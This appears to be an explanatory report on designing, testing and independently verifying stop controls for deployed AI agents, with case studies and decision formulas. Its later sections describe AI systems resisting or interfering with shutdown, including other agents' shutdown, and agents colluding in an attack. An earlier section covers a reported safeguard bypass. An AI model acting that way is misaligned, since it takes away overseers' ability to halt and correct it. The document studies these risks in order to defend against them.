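Railways often have the opposite problem. Greater Anglia, a British train operator, recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons for fear of pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had caught a rider's clothing and strangled her. The bank has an easier choice because it can record who used each halt control, so it can make the control obvious to staff and still trace misuse.

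Halts ordered in good faith can also do a lot of damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a second order to the same effect. A study that Perez cites estimates that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The spill also hurt the region, so the suspension may not explain all of these losses.

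Halting the bank's agent also delays payments that customers want, so the bank needs halts of different sizes, with stricter conditions for the larger ones.

### A stopping rule for the bank's agent

| Who | What they may halt | Evidence they need | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The agent's work on her own accounts, including payments not yet sent | None | A clerk asks which payments she still wants |
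| Clerk or supervisor | One transfer, or all new transfers by the agent for 15 minutes | Something she cannot explain, such as two customers reporting the same error | The duty manager extends or lifts the halt |
| Duty manager | The agent, for every customer | A risk that outweighs the cost of halting | She records her reasons, and someone outside her team reviews them the next day |
| Provider | The model, for every bank that uses it | A serious fault or security breach in the model | It tells the banks what it found and when it expects to restore service |
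| Regulator | The bank's use of the agent, as far as the law allows | A serious risk that the bank has not dealt with | It gives written reasons, and the bank complies while it appeals |

The rule also has to cover a manager who does not answer. At the bank, a clerk's 15-minute halt should continue until a manager has looked at the evidence and lifted it. The Metropolitan Railway had a similar rule in 1898. Railway crews warned approaching trains by fixing small explosive charges, called detonators, to the rail, and a driver who received no further signal after the explosion had to treat the silence as a danger signal.

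Each of these people knows something the others do not. The customer knows best whether she asked for a payment, but she can't tell whether other customers have the same problem. A clerk who reads complaints can tell, and the provider may have seen the fault at another bank. A manager who restarts a system that a clerk has stopped should therefore have to address the clerk's evidence rather than rely on rank.

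Staff should take the landlord's report of a missing or duplicated payment as seriously as a customer's. But he should not be able to halt the agent himself, because that would let him freeze other people's payments.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Some faults develop too quickly for any of these people to stop. On 1 August 2012 a faulty order router at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, flooded the stock market with unwanted trades, and Knight had no rule for disconnecting it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

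Knight had been installing new code on the router's eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and had never retested the function. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg kept buying and selling after those orders had been filled.

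From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. People can also misread a proper alarm. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, operators blamed rising pressure on a familiar fault, and the toxic release that followed killed four workers.

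After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw positions growing in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit, and Knight had not linked the limit to any automatic cut-off. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of stock it had not meant to sell. If those positions grew at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million within the first second.

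Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned or for guiding staff through a serious incident. Its technicians searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. Yet Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

Knight needed a rule to disconnect the router first and look for the fault afterwards. The SEC pointed to one possible trigger, a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The bank can have its payment system compare transfers with customers' requests in the same way. If the agent sends more money than customers have asked it to send, the payment system should refuse new transfers without waiting for a clerk.

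### How likely the harm must be

Most warnings are less clear-cut, and the duty manager has to judge whether the risk outweighs the cost of halting. She can do this using four quantities: the probability of harm if the agent keeps running (*p*), the loss if the harm occurs (*L*), the share of that loss a halt would avert (*s*), and the cost of the halt (*C*).

If she leaves the agent running, the bank can expect to lose *p* × *L* on average. If she halts it, the bank pays *C* and still expects to lose *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L*, the part that the halt comes too late to prevent. Halting is cheaper when

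*C* + *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L* < *p* × *L*, which simplifies to *p* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

The threshold probability is *C* ÷ (*s* × *L*). Suppose a fault could cost $2 million (*L*), and halting the agent for a day costs $50,000 in extra staff and late fees (*C*).

| Halt | Cost | Share of loss averted | Halt if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole agent, before any harm | $50,000 | 100% | 2.5% |
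| The whole agent, after half the harm | $50,000 | 50% | 5% |
| Only transfers to new recipients | $5,000 | 80% | 0.3% |

If the manager puts the probability at 4%, she should halt the whole agent in the first case but not in the second. Waiting for better evidence can therefore make a full halt harder to justify, because the threshold rises as more of the harm becomes unavoidable. The third row shows that she can justify a limited halt on much weaker evidence.

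A threshold of 2.5% also means accepting many false alarms. Suppose the $2 million fault occurs on one day in 1,000, and the bank's monitor detects it 90% of the time but also raises a false alarm on 2% of ordinary days. The chance that an alert signals a real fault is 4.3%, which is above the threshold. If a halt averts the whole loss, the manager should halt the agent at every alert, even though about 22 in 23 are false. Over 1,000 days, she would on average halt it about 21 times, at a cost of just over $1 million, and avert $1.8 million of losses.

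The formula works less well for irreversible harm. The bank can restart its agent tomorrow and compensate a customer for a late fee, but it cannot make leaked medical details private again. When a temporary halt could prevent permanent harm, the manager should halt at a lower probability than the formula gives. Averages are also misleading when a single loss could destroy the company. A 1% chance of losing $200 million has the same average cost as a certain loss of $2 million, but losing $200 million might bankrupt the bank.

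Often nobody knows the probability, especially with a new kind of fault, but the manager can work with a range. If she thinks the probability is between 3% and 10%, she can halt the agent without settling on a figure, because the whole range is above 2.5%. If she thinks it is between 1% and 10%, she could hold only transfers to new recipients while staff investigate.

The formula also doesn't specify whose losses to count. The bank pays for the halt, while customers and landlords may suffer much of the harm if the agent keeps running. A manager who counts only the bank's own losses will stop the agent too late.

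### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed over nearly every part of this calculation. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers that blocked potentially dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days after the release, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw both.

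| Date in 2026 (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the government's directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
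| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

Most of the times given for 11 and 12 June come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the directive was the government's first use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

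The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. A company with such a check could have complied by cutting off far fewer people. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls of this kind.

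In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

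**The government's grounds** came out piecemeal because the directive gave no details of the security concern. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything. Semafor reported that officials also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had used the bypass, but it could not establish what evidence they had.

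Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the government's export control bureau, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs an export licence. Kessler said such letters do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

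Anthropic later tested the bypass on other models. According to its report *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the one attack demonstration that Amazon's researchers had obtained. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and also thought the government's response was disproportionate, though Anthropic had shown her the report.

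If these tests are right, the withdrawal averted very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. In the formula, *s* would be close to zero and the threshold so high that almost no probability could justify the halt. The government's best argument is that nobody knew this on 12 June. Officials believed Mythos was more capable than any other model on the market, and a bypass that reached a little of that capability might have led to more. That could justify a short halt while experts checked, but it is harder to see why the check needed more than two weeks.

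Much of the disruption fell on other people. Anthropic said the recalled model had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Several French politicians argued that countries should not depend on technology that a foreign government can switch off.

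Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong, according to Anthropic. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about serious bypasses. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported the global return on 1 July. Some of Mythos 5's partners still had to wait for approval.

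The two sides had argued without an agreed measure of how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on added capability. These scores would help most if companies and governments agreed in advance which ones justify a withdrawal, and if someone other than the developer did the scoring.

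### Restarting, from the Boeing 737 MAX to the bank

Perez finds that current AI rules contain almost nothing about returning a system to service. Aviation regulators have far more experience with this. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, Europe's regulator followed on 12 March, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. All three acted before investigators had established why two of the aircraft had crashed.

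The problem had several causes. The aircraft's flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down when a sensor gave a false reading. Pilots were not prepared for this, and certification had not caught it. Boeing therefore had to change the software, pilots needed new training, and regulators had to review the design again. The FAA lifted its ban on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, but each aircraft still needed the required corrections before it could fly.

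The FAA required proof that the danger was gone before the aircraft could fly again, which is a better test than a deadline or a complete history of what went wrong. The grounding order had set no date for the return, and the FAA did not require the accident investigation to end first.

The bank can follow the same sequence. Suppose it halts its agent because some landlords have received their rent twice.

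| Stage | Boeing 737 MAX | The bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Regulators ground the fleet | The duty manager halts all transfers by the agent |
| Cause | Investigators trace the crashes to MCAS and how it worked with a sensor and the pilots | Staff reproduce the double payments on a test copy and find that the agent creates a new reference after each restart |
| Fix | New software and pilot training | The provider makes the agent save its references, and clerks learn to spot duplicates |
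| Validation | Regulators review and recertify the aircraft | Someone who did not work on the fix replays the failed payments and a sample of ordinary ones |
| Return | Each aircraft flies only after its own corrections | The agent first pays only known recipients, under a daily cap, and gets its other functions back in stages |

A single manager should be able to halt the agent at two in the morning, but restarting it after a real fault should also need the approval of the person who validated the fix. Otherwise a manager under pressure to clear the backlog could switch it back on too soon. If staff cannot find the cause, the bank can still restart functions the fault does not affect, such as answering questions about opening hours.

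Restarting after a false alarm should be quicker. If a manager had to complete a full investigation after each of the 21 halts in the earlier example, she would soon become reluctant to halt the agent. Once staff have checked the payments that triggered an alert and found nothing wrong, she should be able to record that and restart the agent herself within minutes.

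## Systems that have a reason to avoid being stopped

The bank's plan for halting and restarting its agent assumes that the agent will do nothing to prevent a halt. The ethics codes assume the same in stating that people may suspend a system at any time. An escalator has no goal, so it does nothing to keep itself running. A system that pursues a goal may try to prevent a halt, because it usually cannot reach the goal once halted.

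Suppose the developer trained the agent to pay as many rents as possible on time, and a manager is about to halt it with 200 still unpaid. If the agent can delay the halt, it will pay more rents on time and so score better on the measure used to train it. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent doesn't need a fear of death or a survival instinct to have this reason to avoid being stopped.

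The agent would also need to recognise that people can halt it, and to be able to interfere. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero as an example of a system that can do neither. He also explains that words such as "want" and "know" can just mean that a system acts as if it wanted or knew something.

Researchers disagree about how often a goal would lead a system to resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues argued mathematically in 2021 that, for most goals, the best strategy is to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a result about most possible goals reveals little about how a particular agent will behave. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad adds that an agent may have several goals, and that respect for people's wishes could outweigh the advantage of staying on.

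### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure whether a particular action would help or harm her. It can bypass the switch and act at once, turn itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or turn the robot off.

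Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Switching off yields 0.
- Waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 if she always judges rightly, because she allows the good action and blocks the bad one.

The robot should wait for a human to decide whether to stop it, since her decision gives the robot information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by deferring to a human who always judges correctly, and that it does better whenever it is unsure whether its planned action is good or bad.

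Now suppose she makes mistakes at a rate *e*, blocking good actions and allowing bad ones equally often. Waiting then yields 6 × (1 − *e*) − 4 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*. This is better than acting only while *e* is below 0.4. The limit is much stricter for a more confident robot:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting yields | Waiting yields | Waiting is better if her error rate is below |
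|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 − 10*e* | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10*e* | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 1% |

With these payoffs, the robot should wait only if the human errs less often than the robot expects to err itself. Sometimes it is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. But a robot can be confident and wrong, and then it bypasses the person who could have corrected it.

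A designer cannot solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because the robot would then be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a later paper on the same model, describes this result from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues as a fine balance between too much certainty and too little.

Unnecessary halts give a robot more reason to bypass its supervisor than missed errors do. If the human never blocks a good action, waiting for her decision is never worse than acting, however many bad actions she allows, because the robot would have taken those anyway. Suppose she allows 86% of bad actions, about the share of planted commands that testers of Anthropic's coding agent approved. In the 60% case, waiting is still better, but only if she wrongly blocks fewer than about 9% of good actions.

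The model assumes that the robot's goal is to serve the human's interests and that the human knows what the action is worth to her. It also assumes that they play only once and that her decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this last assumption an important limitation. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

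The main published criticism is that uncertainty does not guarantee deference, which the philosopher Sven Neth argues in a 2025 reply, *Off-switching not guaranteed*. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines cases where the human and the AI each know things the other does not, and finds that giving either of them more information can make the AI wait more often or less often. At the bank, an agent might know that a landlord has changed his account and expect the clerk, who does not know this, to block a correct payment. Better information for clerks is still worth having, but the bank cannot assume that it will make the agent more willing to wait.

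### Learning from interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about its off switch. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, and it earns nothing. This lowers its average reward for outdoor work to about 0.5, so it learns to stay inside, although the designer wanted it to prioritize the boxes outside.

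Orseau and Armstrong wanted a robot to learn as if no one would ever interrupt it again. They call such a learner safely interruptible. It learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. Their method treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of as part of the task. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns:

- **Q-learning** estimates an action's value by assuming that the robot will take the best available action next. If that next action is worth 10 and a human forces a stop worth 0 instead, the method still counts 10. It is already safely interruptible.
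- **Sarsa** counts the action that actually comes next. If a human forces the stop half the time, it counts 5 on average, so the robot learns to avoid the situation. Orseau and Armstrong corrected this by making the method count an action the robot would have chosen itself.

They also proved a version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This is evidence that intelligence alone need not make an agent resist interruption.

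However, the proofs allow the stop button to fail sometimes. A robot that always stops in a certain situation may never learn what would have happened next, so it must ignore some commands at first and obey more reliably over time. Under one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, with its constant set to 1, about 14% of commands would fail after 1,000 steps and 7% after a million. A smaller constant makes failures rarer but gives the robot fewer chances to explore. Such failure rates might be acceptable in a simulation, but a bank could not accept them for an agent that moves money.

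Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to policy search, methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Developers often train language-model agents with such methods, so the bank should not assume that its agent is safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong also suggested that planned halts may need a different solution. An agent that expects a halt at 2 a.m. should accept it but avoid starting a long task at 1:59.

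### The shutdown problem

Thornley's shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems that show why this is hard when the agent meets seemingly innocuous conditions, such as having consistent preferences.

The first theorem is that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to stop anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers the button to be pressed will try to make that happen. Suppose an agent values finishing its work at 100, expects a 50% chance that someone will press the button, and can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%.

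| Value the agent places on shutdown | If it leaves the button alone | If it tries to prevent pressing | If it tries to cause pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 92 | 28 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 120 | 110 | 102 | 118 |

The middle row is the only one in which the agent has no reason to interfere. A designer could try to keep the agent in that row by compensating it for the work that shutdown would leave unfinished. Armstrong, Soares and others explored this approach in 2015. But the value of the unfinished work keeps changing, and a small error in the compensation would give the agent a reason to interfere again.

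The second theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. An agent that can tell a good outcome from a slightly better one will rarely rate finishing and shutting down as exactly equal.

**The third theorem** is that more patient agents, which place more value on later results, will give up more now to influence the button. In the first row of the table, preventing the button press gains the agent 32. If that gain is ten steps away, an agent that discounts the future by 10% a step would give up about 11 now to secure it, while one that discounts by 1% a step would give up about 29. Developers want patient agents for long tasks, so they may be making this problem worse.

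Thorstad replies that Thornley's agent has not received a request to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told. An agent might prefer to keep running until a human asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing could do serious harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Thorstad is mainly concerned with arguments about human extinction, and he thinks it takes strong extra assumptions to conclude that an agent would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

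His reply is less reassuring for ordinary halts. In the earlier bank monitor example, about 22 in 23 alerts were false, but halting at every alert was still worthwhile because a real fault would cost $2 million. An agent that weighed these losses as the bank does would accept the halts, but one that mainly counted completed payments would learn that most halts stop useful work when there is no fault.

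### Proposed solutions

One proposal is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins on a small grid. The agents learned to choose shorter and longer runs almost equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

Thorstad objects that such an agent ignores the benefits of a longer run. If a short run yields one coin and a long one yields ten, the agent averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets ten. The bank might accept this loss if it sets the agent's working hours, because the loss arises only when the agent can choose how long to run. The loss would be larger for an agent that has to keep a long project going.

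Another proposal is to rank obedience to a stop command above every other goal. A sufficiently valuable task could outweigh any finite penalty for disobeying, so Benavoli and colleagues argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) for a scale on which no amount of task reward can make up for disobedience. As Perez notes, this works only if the surrounding systems can bring the agent to a safe state; an infusion pump that obeyed a stop command immediately could still kill a patient.

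Conitzer's 2026 proposal, which Perez also describes, would make shutdown the system's main goal and use restrictions to keep the system from reaching it. A weak system would instead pursue its second goal, which is useful work. A system strong enough to escape the restrictions would switch itself off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that an agent that only seeks its own shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful, so the scheme relies on the restrictions holding during normal work. It also relies on developers to stop building stronger systems once one has switched itself off.

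### A stop that does not need the system's cooperation

In controlled tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown or another system's. Financial Express reported that one such study, from September 2026, does not show that today's systems would resist a shutdown in real use. Perez cautions that the test situations are stylised, that models often suspect a test, and that nobody knows how common the behaviour is outside the laboratory. Thorstad adds that the most comprehensive study involved no task that could do significant harm. DeepMind researchers later found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models.

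The bank can design a halt without first settling how likely resistance is. Perez concludes that instructions and training cannot reliably enforce a stop, and that a stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. In the off-switch game, this means removing the robot's option to act without permission. If the payment system holds a transfer until a clerk approves it, the agent can only wait or give up, however confident it is. Waiting is then the better choice as long as the clerk's error rate is below 60%, compared with 40% when the agent could bypass her.

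The halt must therefore act outside the model, for instance at the payment system. The agent should have no access to the halt control's settings or to the accounts of the people who use it. It should also be unable to delay or edit the alerts sent to those people, because an agent that controls what they see can prevent a halt without tampering with the control itself.

Cooperation is still useful, since a willing agent can finish its current step and list its unfinished tasks. The bank can combine a cooperative stop with a forced one, as a machine designer combines controlled braking with a timer that cuts the power. The manager asks the agent to finish its step, and five seconds later the payment system blocks the agent whatever it has done. At two actions a second, the agent could take ten more in that time, so if the manager suspects that it is working around its restrictions, she should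 block it immediately and without warning.

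## Testing whether a deployed system can be stopped

In theory, the bank can now block its agent within five seconds of a manager's order, but this assumes that the agent, the payment system and the staff will all respond as expected. The bank will have evidence of whether they do once someone has halted the agent while it was busy, timed the halt and checked that nothing kept running.

Managers can be confident about plans they have not tested. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) describes a survey of industrial plants by SANS, which trains cybersecurity staff. Every security chief who answered expected the plant to keep running if an attack took down its ordinary computer systems, and 62% were counting on manual controls temporarily. Of the 696 practitioners in the survey, only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours,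 and 40% did not know.

The two groups may disagree less than it seems, since a chief who expects to manage "temporarily" might mean for a day. The survey also reached far fewer chiefs than practitioners and was not about AI. But only 14% of the chiefs reported routine technical testing, so most had little evidence for their confidence.

### The stop test, step by step

The exit test described earlier covers one customer's conversation. This one halts the whole agent, including everything it has started.

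1. List everything the agent can reach. The list covers its tools, keys, accounts, sub-agents and scheduled jobs, including those at other companies. SANS suggests picking one service account (an account that software uses to log in) at random and timing how long staff take to find out what it can reach. If they need two days, they cannot confirm within minutes that the agent has stopped.
2. Choose realistic moments to interrupt it. Good ones are halfway through a transfer, just before a scheduled job, on a Friday with a full payment queue, and while an outside service is down. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military systems, adds tasks that the agent could finish only by exceeding its permissions.
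3. Have the assigned person give the order without warning. The tester plants a harmless fault, such as duplicate payments between the bank's own test accounts, and waits for the staff on duty to notice. The engineer who built the halt control should not help, because he will probably be asleep when a real fault occurs at two in the morning. One observer has to know about the drill so that he can call it off.
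4. Time each stage. Eurasia Review separates detecting the problem, deciding what to do, delivering the order and confirming its effect. With only a total, the bank would not know which stage to speed up.
5. Check from outside that all activity has ceased. Testers read the records of the systems that received the agent's requests, such as the payment system and the e-mail server. They also try the agent's old keys to see whether any still work, and keep watching until its next scheduled job should have started, which may be after midnight.
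6. Inspect the state left behind. Testers compare the payments that went out with what customers asked for, look for half-finished transfers and check that staff have saved the records.
7. Restart the agent. Testers check that it pays nobody twice and that the restart has not restored keys the bank meant to withdraw. They also time how long staff take to clear the backlog.

Suppose the bank runs this test on a Friday morning.

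| Time | Event | Source of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | The first planted duplicate payment goes out | Payment system |
| 11:04 | The monitor alerts the duty manager | Alert log |
| 11:12 | She orders the halt, and six seconds later her screen shows "stopped" | Halt control |
| 11:31 | A sub-agent sends its last e-mail | E-mail server |
| 11:50 | Staff confirm that nothing is still running | All the systems on the list |

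The halt took 31 minutes, although the manager's screen suggests it took six seconds. The sub-agent kept working for 19 of those minutes after her order. Without the e-mail server's log, the bank would have recorded a success.

The bank should set a time limit for each stage before the test, based on how quickly the agent could do harm. It also has to decide what to do about missing records. If the e-mail server keeps no log, the test does not show whether the sub-agent stopped. Eurasia Review calls control "unverified" in such a case and argues that the organisation should reduce the system's permissions. The bank could withdraw the agent's e-mail access until the server keeps a log.

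### Stand-down drills

In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a "stand-down drill" for any organisation considering AI agents, especially in national security or critical infrastructure. The organisation orders an agent to stand down, then checks that it can no longer access any systems and has stopped all activity. Both checks are necessary because an idle agent with a working access key could resume later, and an agent that has lost its keys might continue through a sub-agent that has its own.

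*Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, by Tsipursky, argues that organisations should give agents no access to systems until they are sure the agents will stop. Taken literally, this would make it impossible to run a drill that withdraws an agent's access, because the agent would have none to withdraw. Tsipursky describes a version of the drill for broadband companies that avoids this problem. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes, including a queued update to a customer's account and a pending message to a supplier. Halfway through, the company withdraws the agent's permission.

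Staff then check independently that the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, any tasks the agent delegated have ended, and the logs recorded what happened. The company gives the agent wider permissions only after a successful test. Tsipursky would also start with a credential that expires at a set time and apply the same time limit to every delegated task. Testers revoke the credential before it expires, and if that fails, the expiry still limits how long the agent can continue.

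Homeland Security Newswire argues that shutdown drills must test agents together. Its main evidence is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were research systems with reduced safeguards, but testing them one at a time could still have missed what they did together.

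Agents may also interfere with each other's shutdown. Financial Express reports that Knecht and colleagues tested 17 models in September 2026 and found such interference in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% in control experiments. Interference was more common with more agents and when the shutdown was harder to reverse. Explicitly telling agents not to interfere reduced it but did not eliminate it.

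The bank's agents may behave differently, but the bank has good reason to vary the number of agents in its drills and to test both suspension and shutdown. It also has to record separately how each agent responds when its own supervisor interrupts it, because Knecht and colleagues did not study that situation.

Ordinary software can also interfere with a halt, because a program that coordinates several agents may treat a halted one as crashed and start a replacement. With 12 agents, there are 4,095 possible groups to halt, far too many to test. The bank could begin by halting one agent while the other eleven keep working, and then halt all twelve at once.

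### The NIST, NSA and CISA guide

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable AI agents, which they call "super intelligence" agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the practices, which cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

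The guide recommends that organisations build ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly, and assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in these controls. It also recommends drills, a scale for scoring incident severity, and independent external auditors. Before each training run, evaluation or deployment, organisations should assess the risks and go ahead only if their leaders are satisfied with them.

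Organisations should also "test and red-team" their controls before use, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Red-teaming a control means attacking it to find its weaknesses. Both humans and AI systems should do this, but AI systems should do it only where their unplanned actions could not harm critical systems. The bank could therefore let an AI system try to defeat the halt control on a copy of its payment system, but not on the real one.

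The guide calls for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as misbehaving agents. A tester at the bank could switch off the monitor and see whether the agent halts. After an incident, organisations should confirm that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents. They can also replay the incident to check whether the improved controls would have caught it.

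The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, but say the practices may also apply to those that deploy them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises the guide's list of what to monitor. The list covers the model, the program that connects it to its tools, the computer it runs on and the network, but leaves out the accounts and digital keys through which a deployed agent acts.

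This is a fair criticism of the monitoring advice, though the guide does tell organisations to revoke any credentials an agent has accessed. The bank should add its login system's records to the list.

The guide is voluntary, but National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. A bank that had never run a drill might then find it harder to defend itself in court after an incident.

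NIST has also published a report on a workshop it held in May with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants discussed tabletop exercises on agent failures, in which staff talk through an emergency without shutting anything down.

A tabletop exercise can reveal that two managers each expect the other to give the order to stop an agent. It cannot show whether the agent would stop, and it is less useful if people needed for the halt are absent. In the SANS survey, security chiefs said 83% of their exercises required the IT security team to take part, but only 58% required plant managers and frontline staff. A bank would make the same mistake by rehearsing a halt without the clerks who would have to take over the payments.

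### Independent checks and public documentation

California's executive order calls for independent verification of shutdown mechanisms but gives no inspector the power to demand a test. Jason Goldman, one of the state's four advisers according to Financial Express, asked who verifies that a company's safety claims are true and that its model can be shut down.

Tsipursky argues that an outside evaluator could confirm that an agent's access has ended even when the service provider reports no problems. To be independent in practice, the evaluator would need to choose when the halt happens and read the logs of the systems the agent acts on. If the company chooses the day and supplies a summary afterwards, the evaluator is mostly checking paperwork. To check OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds, for example, an evaluator would have to start the timing and see the requests that reached the models afterwards.

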